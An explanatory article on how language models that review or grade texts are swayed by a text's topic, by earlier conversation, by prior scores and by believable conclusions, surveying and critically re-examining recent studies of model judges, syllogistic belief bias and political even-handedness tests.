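# Topic bias in language models that review texts without session memory

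## What does a reviewer without memory still bring to a text?

Topic bias in a language model that reviews texts is a tendency to score a text higher or lower because of its subject, regardless of its quality. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now grade essays, compare answers from other programs and estimate the quality of research papers. People who want an impartial review often open a new session so that earlier conversations can't influence it. The model in that session, called a fresh instance, receives only the review instructions and the text, with no record of how the text came about. It still has everything it learned in training, including expectations about subjects.

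A researcher could write two versions of a short study report, one describing 200 virus samples and comparing their genes, the other describing 200 students and their questionnaire answers. Both have a clear question, equally careful sampling, a suitable analysis and the same stated limits. The researcher gives each version to a separate fresh instance and asks for a score from 1 to 4. The virus report gets 3.2 and the questionnaire report 2.8. These scores are made up, but the subjects are based on a real finding. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) found that words about viruses were more common in the higher-scoring half of 73,489 health and life-science articles, and that "questionnaire" was more common in the lower-scoring half. He had no independent measure of the articles' quality, so these differences may reflect quality rather than topic bias.

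### How a model reviewer works

A model reviewer is a language model that someone asks to score, compare or criticise a text. The research literature calls the practice LLM-as-a-judge, and Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduce it to one line:

verdict ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text under review and C is whatever surrounds it, usually a template of instructions and sometimes earlier dialogue. ⊕ joins the two into a single input, and P is the model's probability distribution over possible continuations of that input. The model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. A score is one of those pieces. The instructions can also call for a yes or no, a choice between two texts, or a pick from a list.

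Thelwall's procedure is typical. He took the wording of his instructions from the Research Excellence Framework, the United Kingdom's national assessment of university research. The framework defines quality as rigour, originality and significance, and grades it from 1\* (nationally relevant) to 4\* (world leading). For each article, the model wrote a short report and a score on each criterion, then an overall report and score. Thelwall submitted every article five times and averaged the overall scores.

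A language model has no step that assesses a text's quality separately from its subject. The word "questionnaire" enters the same calculation as the sample size and the choice of statistical test, and any of them can change the probability that the model outputs a 3 rather than a 2. The subject can therefore affect the score even if the written review never mentions it.

### Weights and context

A model can draw on two sources, its weights and its context. The weights are numbers fixed by training and are identical in every session. The context is everything the model can read in the current session, including system instructions and earlier messages. Researchers call the knowledge in these two sources parametric and contextual, as *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) does. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* describes the context as a "working memory" and contrasts it with the large body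 of text on which the company trained the model.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which programs reach its Claude models as stateless by default, so the calling program has to send the whole conversation with every request. If a program starts a new session by sending only the instructions and the report, the model has nothing else in its context. A new chat in a consumer product may not be a fresh instance, since the product may add stored memories or the user's standing instructions. A new session leaves the model's weights unchanged, because only further training alters them.

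If a model's weights carry an expectation such as "questionnaire studies tend to be weak", it persists across sessions. Thelwall suggests that such an expectation could have come from the human writing on which the model was trained, or from the later stage in which developers tune the model's answers with human feedback. Neither leaves anything in the session that a user could find and delete.

### The residual topic prior

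The residual topic prior is the part of a fresh instance's verdict that depends on the text's topic when the text's quality is held fixed. "Prior" comes from statistics, where it means an expectation held before seeing the evidence.

Let S be the score, q the quality of the text and t its topic. Write E[S | q, t] for the average score, over many runs, of texts with quality q on topic t. Topic independence is the property that texts of equal quality get the same expected score whatever their topic:

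E[S | q, t] = E[S | q]

The residual topic prior is the departure from it:

b(t) = E[S | q, t] − E[S | q]

If the pool holds equally many virus and questionnaire reports at each level of quality, and sound reports average 3.2 on viruses and 2.8 on questionnaires, then E[S | q] for sound reports is 3.0, so b(virus) = +0.2 and b(questionnaire) = −0.2. Because b(t) is relative to the model's own average for texts of the same quality, a model that scores every subject half a point too high is lenient but has a b(t) of zero for every topic. Writing b(t) without a q assumes that the shift is the same for good and bad texts, which may be false.

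q is the hard quantity to estimate, because an evaluator rarely has matched pairs and usually has different reports on each subject, with an average score per subject. Suppose each subject has 100 reports, each either sound (true quality 3) or weak (true quality 2). The table gives three invented situations, with the virus figure first in each pair of figures.

| | Sound reports out of 100 | Score of a sound report | Score of a weak report | Average score | Difference at equal quality |
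|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 and 40 | 3.0 and 3.0 | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.8 and 2.4 | 0 |
| B | 60 and 60 | 3.2 and 2.8 | 2.2 and 1.8 | 2.8 and 2.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 40 and 80 | 3.2 and 2.8 | 2.2 and 1.8 | 2.6 and 2.6 | 0.4 |

An evaluator who sees only the average scores cannot tell case A from case B. In case A, the model scores every report correctly and the virus reports happen to be better. In case B, the reports are equally good and the whole gap comes from the topic. Case C is more worrying because the averages are equal even though every questionnaire report scores 0.4 lower than a virus report of the same quality. Average scores alone therefore cannot show whether the model has a topic prior.

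A further difficulty is that somebody has to supply q. Thelwall defines bias as systematic deviation from the "correct" score, which might be the mean or most common score from a large group of experts. But experts' scores also differ by subject. He cites an earlier analysis of 122,331 articles from the 2021 national assessment, in which education and qualitative research seemed to attract lower expert scores, and says that whether this is a human bias is perhaps a philosophical question. If q is the expert score, a model that reproduces the experts' prejudices exactly has b(t) = 0, because the formula can only detect prejudices that are absent from the measure of quality.

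### Noise, style and recognition

Even for the matched pair of reports, the gap between 3.2 and 2.8 might have nothing to do with topic. The simplest other explanation is chance. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three models as judges three times each on the same inputs, with the same prompts and settings. They measured each model's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the models labelled summaries as faithful or unfaithful to their source, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they picked the better of two chatbot conversations, Qwen 3 was again the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The noise floor is the difference between verdicts when the same model reviews the same input twice, and one score per report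 cannot show that a gap exceeds it. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but does not change b(t).

Consistent scores do not show that a reviewer is accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores averaged 23 points above the human raters' scores and correlated with them at only 0.275. Because the judges were small and the answers came from a very weak model, larger systems may not be off by the same amount, but they could also be consistently wrong.

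A preference for a writing style is harder to tell apart from a topic prior, because style tends to vary with subject. The word most strongly associated with high scores in Thelwall's data was "we", rather than a topic word such as "virus" or "gene". *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers of research papers, found inflated scores for submissions with the stylistic features of machine-written text. It also found that the models undervalued research on bias, fairness and limitations, which looks like a topic effect. Some of that effect may be a reaction to tone, because papers on those subjects tend to use negative words. In papers written by a language model, where the tone stayed positive throughout, scores rose with the number of negative keywords.

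A model's weights may hold traces of a particular published paper or a famous author, and recognizing either can influence its verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) catalogues twelve biases of model reviewers, including extra credit for a fabricated citation, different treatment of answers that carry a well-known model's name, and preference for the reviewer's own output. The paper generally tests for a bias by changing a feature that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes, with an unaltered repeat to measure how often it changes anyway. Topic is not among the twelve. Testing for topic bias while holding quality fixed takes much more work, because changing a study's subject changes nearly every sentence, whereas a false reference can be added to an answer without altering the rest. In principle, recognition can be distinguished from a topic prior because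 it requires a text or name covered in training, while a topic prior would also affect an unpublished report by an unknown student.

### Knowledge that helps and knowledge that distorts

A reviewer should bring some expectations to a text. Suppose the virus report claims that its virus survives an hour of boiling. A reviewer without background knowledge would have to take this at face value, while one that knows the established findings will ask for much stronger evidence. The score then drops because of a claim in the report itself, and the same claim would deserve the same doubt in any other report. But if the questionnaire report has a good sample and a suitable analysis and loses marks because many surveys have neither, the reviewer is penalizing it for flaws in other people's surveys.

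Expectations about a group can make scores more accurate on average while treating individual texts unfairly. Suppose a reviewer's reading of a text is right on average but imprecise, and the reviewer scores the text halfway between that reading and the average quality for its topic. In situation A, average quality is 2.8 for virus reports and 2.4 for questionnaires, so a sound report with a true quality of 3.0 gets an expected score of 2.9 on the first topic and 2.7 on the second. If quality is hard enough to judge from the text, this habit reduces the total error across all texts. Someone forecasting average quality might well adopt it, but a reviewer should not, because whoever submitted a sound survey asked for a verdict on that survey. The arithmetic also suggests that the topic should count for less as the text supplies more evidence about itself, although whether language models weigh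 evidence this way is an empirical question.

Whether a piece of knowledge helps can also depend on the instructions. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a test in which a model answered a question about treating toothache at home, based on a passage full of absurd advice, including sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o, as judge, had to decide only whether the response matched the reference answer, "yes". The response did match, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the remedies were dangerous. That objection would be right in a medical review, but it was irrelevant to this task. Over 50 such judgements, agreement between GPT-4o and a human annotator was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 between human annotators.

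In the same study, when GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% if the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% if a plausible passage contradicted it. A reviewer may therefore miss a false but plausible claim in a report, even if the model learned the correct fact in training. These experiments tested single facts, so extending the result to whole topics is an inference.

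### A strong and a weak demand

How much topic independence is needed depends on how the scores will be used. The strong requirement is the definition itself, that texts of equal quality get equal expected scores on every topic, so b(t) = 0 for all t. A funder who ranks virus projects against survey projects needs this, or something close to it. The weak requirement is only that, within one topic, the better text gets the higher expected score, so E[S | q₁, t] > E[S | q₂, t] whenever q₁ > q₂.

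The model in situation B meets the weak demand but not the strong one. It gives a sound questionnaire report 2.8 and a poor one 1.8, which is the right order. The deduction is the same for both, so it would not affect a student's choice between two drafts of the same report. A topic prior fails the weak demand when it erases or reverses the differences within a subject, for instance if every questionnaire study gets 2 regardless of its design.

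A reviewer can also meet the strong demand without meeting the weak one. If it gives every text a 3, its scores don't depend on topic, but they are useless because they don't separate good texts from bad ones.

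## What does starting a new session remove?

A new session removes the earlier conversation, which may include the instructions that produced the text, the reasons for each choice in it, and verdicts on it or other texts. Researchers measure how much this material influences a review by having the same model review the same text with and without it.

### The conversation that produced the text

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model finds more errors in a text when it can't see how the text was produced. Song had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, produce 30 texts in Korean (ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each, 150 in all. One function for counting business days treated Saturdays as working days, and one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. The same model then reviewed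 every text three times under each of four conditions.

| Condition | What the reviewer could read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Context-aware subagent (a separate session) | The text and the prompt that produced it | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
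| Repeated review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review reports. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A review that lists eight problems and catches two of the five errors has a precision of 25%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of about 31%. A review that flagged every line would catch every error, but its low precision would keep its F1 low. Song calculated F1 for each text and then averaged the scores, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two. Even in a new session, the model missed almost three quarters of the planted errors.

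The new session has the highest F1 in the table, but only its lead over the repeated review is robust. The first version of the paper claimed a significant advantage over all three alternatives, based on tests that used only the first run. The new session's F1 was 37.2% in that run but fell to 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two, and it did not have the highest F1 in either.

Song also found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. That run had an F1 of only 19.4%, and excluding it raised the condition's average from 24.5% to 27.1%.

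Song then repeated the tests on the averages across runs. The new session's advantage over the repeated review had a p-value of 0.004, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the conditions did not really differ. The p-value was 0.057 against the subagent and 0.26 against the single same-session review, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. Including the suspect run would have lowered both to 0.043, so the broader claim depended on 30 doubtful reviews. The records of the other runs also lack the model's raw output, and Song calls them unverified.

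Even the robust comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the old conversation, because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the new-session reviewers in English. Claude may reason better in English, but Song's matching program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it could have given the English reviews too little credit. It is unknown which group the language difference favored overall.

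The repeated review is also a second attempt, unlike the review in a new session. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, a follow-up with the same 30 texts, Song (2026) kept nearly all the reviews in Korean and ran each in a new session. Adding a second, independent review lowered F1 from 0.376 to 0.263. (The single review's 0.376 is higher than the new session's 28.6% in the first experiment because Song had changed the matching program.) Recall rose from 0.529 to 0.620, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per text. Asking again can therefore lower F1 even when the reviewer sees no earlier conversation, and this may explain part of the original gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the repeated review in the first experiment listed no more problems than the single one.

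A new session is therefore the better choice for a second review, but Song's data don't show that reviewing in a new session is better than reviewing once in the old one.

### Verdicts on other texts

An evaluator can save money by judging many items in one conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether the earlier verdicts change the later ones, which the paper calls the accumulated message effect. Twelve models judged 63 items, answering yes or no to whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each item came with no history or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

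For 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer over ten attempts differed from its most common answer without a history. Chance probably explains few of these changes, since answers to the same item without a history were 96.9% consistent on average.

The direction of the change is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Temkit's bias score is the share of answers that match a target after a history, minus the share that match it without one. The target is "yes" for mostly positive histories and "no" for mostly negative or balanced ones. By this formula, every kind of history made "yes" more likely. "Yes" became 5.3 percentage points more common after mostly positive histories, while "no" became 11.3 points less common after mostly negative ones and 10.1 points less common after balanced ones.

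Temkit nevertheless describes the overall result as a push towards "no", with negative histories producing more negative answers. Other parts of the paper support the formula instead. In a separate test on code, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave "yes" an average probability of 0.13 without a history and a higher one after either kind of skewed history. The same model rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" all ten times without a history, and approved it all ten times after mostly negative verdicts. The data show that earlier verdicts change later ones, but not that a run of rejections makes another more likely.

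Negative histories had a larger effect than positive ones, regardless of direction. On the same items, the average size of the shift was 16.9 points after negative histories and 11.1 after positive ones, a ratio of 1.52. To test whether the word "no" or the idea of rejection was responsible, Temkit asked instead whether the code should be rejected, but the test was too small to tell, with only 21 items and two models.

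Overall, 5 earlier turns shifted answers about as much as 50. Temkit infers that models pick up a pattern quickly instead of accumulating evidence, but it has no data on fewer than five turns. To test whether position mattered, Temkit placed five negative-leaning turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn conversation in which the other 45 verdicts were balanced. The bias scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, which Temkit takes to mean that any five skewed turns are enough to shift answers. But 50 balanced turns alone gave the same two models scores of −0.30 and −0.45, an average of about −0.38, so the five skewed turns may have added nothing.

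A simpler explanation for the flat curve is that the presence of earlier verdicts matters more than their number. Temkit replaced the 50 balanced verdicts with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and the scores shrank to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier judging, and a smaller part came from having any earlier conversation. Llama is a partial exception to the flat curve, because its probability of "yes" rose further between 5 and 50 turns.

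Conversation history shifts a model's answers most on borderline items. Temkit measured this shift as Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation. It was −0.36 for items on which a model's answers varied most without a history, and −0.15 for those on which they never varied.

### An earlier score for the same text

Anchoring is the tendency of a number seen beforehand to pull a later estimate towards it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for it in eight model reviewers. They used GPT-5.2 to write 20 competent but unexceptional texts, and the reviewers scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

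The researchers tested each text with three prompts. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. The second also said that the text was a revision. The third added to the revision notice an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. Since the text never changed and the prior score was unrelated to it, an independent reviewer would give the same average score with all three prompts. The table compares the third prompt with the baseline.

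| Model | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

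Here d is the change in the average score divided by the typical spread of the scores. Claude's scores changed the most in points, but they also varied more than GPT-4.1's, so Claude's d is smaller. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lay below zero.

The prior score itself may not have caused these changes. The third prompt also added an attempt number and rearranged the surrounding lines, and the researchers did not test a version with an irrelevant number in the same place. They also used no prior scores above the pass mark, so the experiment does not show whether a high score would raise the next one.

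Closer tests of GPT-4.1 gave mixed results. On one piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision notice and to 4.36 with the full set of details, and the probabilities of the score digits were almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. The first result looks like a response to the information that the text had failed before, and the second looks more like ordinary anchoring.

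Telling the model to ignore the earlier score did not reliably help. On the same summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.46 with such a warning and by 0.43 without it. The warning worked better on real, hand-labelled messages from a marketing-compliance system. Supplying a wrong earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving such details out where possible. Starting a new session does this only if nobody adds them again.

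### What can make a new session less than fresh

Anything in the context can affect the model's verdict, so an evaluator should check everything the model receives besides the text and the scoring criteria. Experiments support some of the items below, but the risks from stored memory, search results and the author's hopes are inferences from this principle.

- System instructions can carry more than the task. In *Context Over Content*, three judge models became more lenient towards identical responses when one sentence in the system instructions warned of the consequences of low scores for the evaluated model. Temkit points out that commercial services may also add instructions that their users can't see.
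- Stored user memory may tell the model who the author is, what the author believes or how an earlier draft fared.
- Project files may include old drafts, feedback or sample texts. *Interpretive Anchoring for Culturally Situated LLM Evaluation* warns that irrelevant reference examples can distort where a judge draws the line. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies a bias from the score attached to a reference answer.
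- Search results can help a reviewer check a fact, but they can also bring in the author's name or other people's opinions of the text.
- The request itself can give away the author's hopes or the revision number, as in "This is my third draft and I think it's finally ready." An author's explanations can also draw attention away from the text. In one of Song's pilot reviews, three of the four new findings criticized the author's answers to questions instead of the document.

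### Why the topic prior cancels out

These experiments change the context and keep the weights fixed. If c₀ is a fresh context and c₁ the same context with something added, a scoring experiment of this kind measures

E[S | q, t, c₁] − E[S | q, t, c₀]

Suppose a fresh instance gives the virus report 3.2 and the equally good questionnaire report 2.8, and a low prior score lowers each by 0.4. The measured effect is −0.4 for both reports, just as it would be if the fresh instance had given both 3.0. The topic prior b(t) is part of a report's score both with and without the low prior score, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Temkit relies on this cancellation when arguing that anything a model has memorized about an item should not distort the measured shift.

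Comparisons between kinds of text don't show whether a fresh instance favors some topics. Context affected code less than any other category in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment and more than any other in Temkit's, but neither result shows how generously a fresh instance scores code. Song's new-session reviewer had an F1 of 40.7% on code and 20.7% on presentation scripts, but the errors planted in code may have been easier to find. In the follow-up, the reviewer did better on documents than on code.

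*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues) found that trained beliefs sway models' ratings of persuasive writing. Starting a new session does not remove those beliefs.

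## Does the model mistake a believable conclusion for a good argument?

Beliefs that a model acquired in training are easiest to detect when it reviews logical arguments, because logic has an exact standard of quality. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity does not depend on whether the premises or the conclusion are actually true, so a reviewer judging validity should give the same verdict on every argument of the same form, whatever its subject.

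### Two syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that together relate three terms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example that is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion:

All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

If every mammal is among the things that walk, and every whale is a mammal, then every whale must be among the things that walk. The conclusion is false only because the first premise is false. Another of their examples is invalid but has a believable conclusion:

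All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

All three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If "mice" replaces "roses", the argument keeps its form and its premises are still true, but its conclusion, that mice are flowers, is false. The form is therefore invalid, even though the conclusion about roses is true.

The content effect, which psychologists also call belief bias, is the tendency to judge an inference by whether its content is believable instead of whether it is valid. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people often accepted invalid syllogisms that had plausible conclusions. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested language models in 2022 and found the effect in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule.

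### A test of 14 models

Poddar and colleagues wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises in reverse order and one with both changes. In one nonsense variant, "All calculators are machines" became "All blargs are zimons". Fourteen models judged the 160 items "correct" or "incorrect" under four prompt styles and three randomness settings, which gave 26,880 verdicts.

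An item is congruent if the argument is valid and its conclusion believable, or if the argument is invalid and its conclusion unbelievable. Otherwise it is incongruent. The models were on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate on congruent items. The gap ranged from 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B to −13.7 for Gemma 3 27B, which was more accurate on incongruent items. It was 31.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

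These gaps reflect more than belief. Nonsense conclusions counted as unbelievable, so the four kinds of item were very unequal in number. The paper's totals imply 18 valid and believable items, 58 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 64 invalid and unbelievable. A model that always answered "incorrect" would get 64 of the 82 congruent items right but only 20 of the 78 incongruent ones, a gap of 52 percentage points unrelated to belief.

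The same counts show how large a gap to expect from any model that ignores believability. If it accepts a share h of valid arguments and rejects a share r of invalid ones, the expected gap is

(18h + 64r)/82 − (58h + 20r)/78 ≈ 0.52 × (r − h)

The table applies this formula to six of the models, using acceptance and rejection rates that follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments rejected | Expected gap if belief played no part | Measured gap |
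|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 98% | 43 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 91% | 23 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 100% | 30 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 91% | 2 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 100% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 46% | −25 | −13.7 |

The calculation is rough, since models may treat nonsense words differently from real ones. Even so, it suggests that belief need not explain any of the gap for Qwen3-Next Thinking, because that model rejects so many valid arguments. Most of the smaller gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does look like a content effect. Gemma accepts too many arguments, which pushes its gap below zero and may hide an ordinary content effect of about 11 points. Averaged over all 14 models, the expected gap is about 7 points, so general leniency or strictness could account for more than half of the 10.8-point gap.

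Four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, had gaps below 2 points and were at least 99% accurate. When nonsense words replaced the real ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on 99.2% of the syllogisms, compared with 81.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing the words is close to an ideal topic swap, because it removes the subject without changing the logical form.

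### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause of the content effect in the models' internal calculations. They used 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 possible combinations of premises, half with conclusions that are true in the real world and half with false ones. Their measure of the content effect compares accuracy separately for valid and invalid arguments:

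CE = ½ × [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

The content effect (CE) is the average of two gaps in a model's accuracy between plausible and implausible conclusions, one for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. A model that rejects every argument has a CE of zero, because plausibility makes no difference to its accuracy within either group. Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 60.9% of those with an implausible one. It rejected 98.0% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but only 67.5% of those with plausible ones. The gaps are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, so its CE is 0.348. Across ten open models that answered without writing out their reasoning, CE ranged from 0.063 to 0.418.

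To find out how a model represents validity, the researchers recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, just before it gave its verdict. At each layer they averaged the activations for arguments that the model called valid, and subtracted the average for those that it called invalid:

v(validity) = mean activation for "valid" − mean activation for "invalid"

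The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers grouped the arguments by the model's own answers, including its mistakes, to learn what the model treats as valid. They then had the model classify 1,056 single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", as true or false, and computed a plausibility direction in the same way.

Next they checked whether these directions control the model's answers. They added the validity vector to the model's activations when it was about to call an argument invalid, and subtracted the vector when it was about to call one valid. This flipped nearly every answer when done in the late layers, but almost none in the early layers. The plausibility vector had the same effect on answers about truth.

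The validity and plausibility vectors were similar. In the paper's two main example models, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Vectors for two unrelated distinctions, harmful against harmless requests and broader against narrower categories, had similarities to validity between −0.17 and 0.13. The overlap between validity and plausibility therefore isn't just a result of asking the model for one of two answers.

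Greater overlap also predicted a larger CE. In a regression over 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in CE under the same style of prompting (p = 0.017). Bertolazzi and colleagues then added or subtracted the plausibility vector while the model was judging validity. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one late layer where this flipped more than three quarters of the verdicts, and in Qwen3-4B it flipped about half. Pushing the activations towards "true" thus makes a model answer "valid". This follows in part from the overlap, since a vector that points partly along the validity direction will shift validity verdicts. The experiment doesn't prove that reading a believable conclusion produces the same push, although that is the natural explanation.

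Finally, the researchers subtracted the average activation during the truth task from the average during the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it while the model judged syllogisms. CE fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B, with accuracy almost unchanged, and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. The reported rise in Qwen3-14B's accuracy, from 86.54% to 96.70%, is less certain. The paper gives the same 96.70% for that model when it reasons step by step, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer for its good results, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

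The overlap can't be the whole explanation. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, CE fell to between −0.006 and 0.147, but the similarity of the two directions did not change significantly. Reasoning seems to let the models reach the right verdict despite the overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the overlap arises because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so validity rarely appears there without truth.

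### What the 2026 results add

Nobody seems to have published comparable syllogism results for the leading models of 2026. Since some models of 2025 already made almost no errors, newer ones are unlikely to have large gaps on such simple arguments. The problem has not disappeared from research, however. SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, devoted a 2026 task to it, and the organizers described the extent to which language models can learn to reason independently of content as still disputed. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

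Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Of two equally accurate systems, the one whose mistakes depend less on whether the conclusion is believable therefore scores higher. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) reached a perfect score of 100 on the first part of the task by using a lookup table instead of a language model to decide validity. Their system extracts the logical form of each syllogism, partly with a model's help, and checks it against the 24 classically valid forms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar conversion to logical form, and says that there is still no simple and effective way to separate content from formal reasoning, particularly across languages.

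*DERELAB* (2026) tested defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but should drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The study found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. With its extended thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B had a gap of only 0.008 on one reasoning type. Reviewers also revise their first impressions as they read, so this task is somewhat closer to reviewing than a syllogism is.

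Reasoning about duties is closer to the arguments in essays on policy or ethics. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five older models on inferences about what is obligatory or permitted. Some had premises that conflict with common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". On inferences from a single premise, GPT-4o was right 94.0% of the time when the content agreed with common sense and 72.3% when it didn't. With nonsense words it was right 87.3% of the time, so conflict with common sense lowered its accuracy more than the lack of familiar content did.

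The paper lists Phi-4 as an exception that scored higher on content that contradicts common sense (88.0%) than on content that agrees with it (75.9%). These two figures were probably swapped in a misprint. The other models' percentages imply that 200 problems agreed with common sense and 220 contradicted it, and 88.0% of 220 is not a whole number, while both figures fit if swapped. The effect was weaker and less regular on Ozeki and colleagues' syllogisms. GPT-4o had a gap of only 4.4 points, and Llama 3.1 8B did better when the content contradicted common sense.

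Their problems also show that an exact standard can become debatable in ordinary language. In formal logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. According to the answer key, "You can choose to take care of your health" therefore follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the inference because "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional, and many human readers would agree.

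### Paired prompts on political questions

Most contested questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, have no answer key for judging how good each side's case is, but an evaluator can compare how a model treats opposite sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a test, called paired prompts. Each pair contains two requests on one issue from opposing political perspectives, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs covered 150 topics and included requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

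Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the two responses in each pair. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points gets a low score. The grader also recorded whether each response acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused the request.

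Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four very small. The Claude models ran with system instructions that include guidance on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system instructions. The questions were mainly about US politics, and each model gave a single response to a short request. Developers have since replaced the models.

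These scores measure how a model writes on request, which is a different task from grading. A person who asks for an essay against gun control has already chosen its conclusion, and the model only has to argue for it well. A model could write equally strong essays for both sides and still grade one of them lower when reviewing them.

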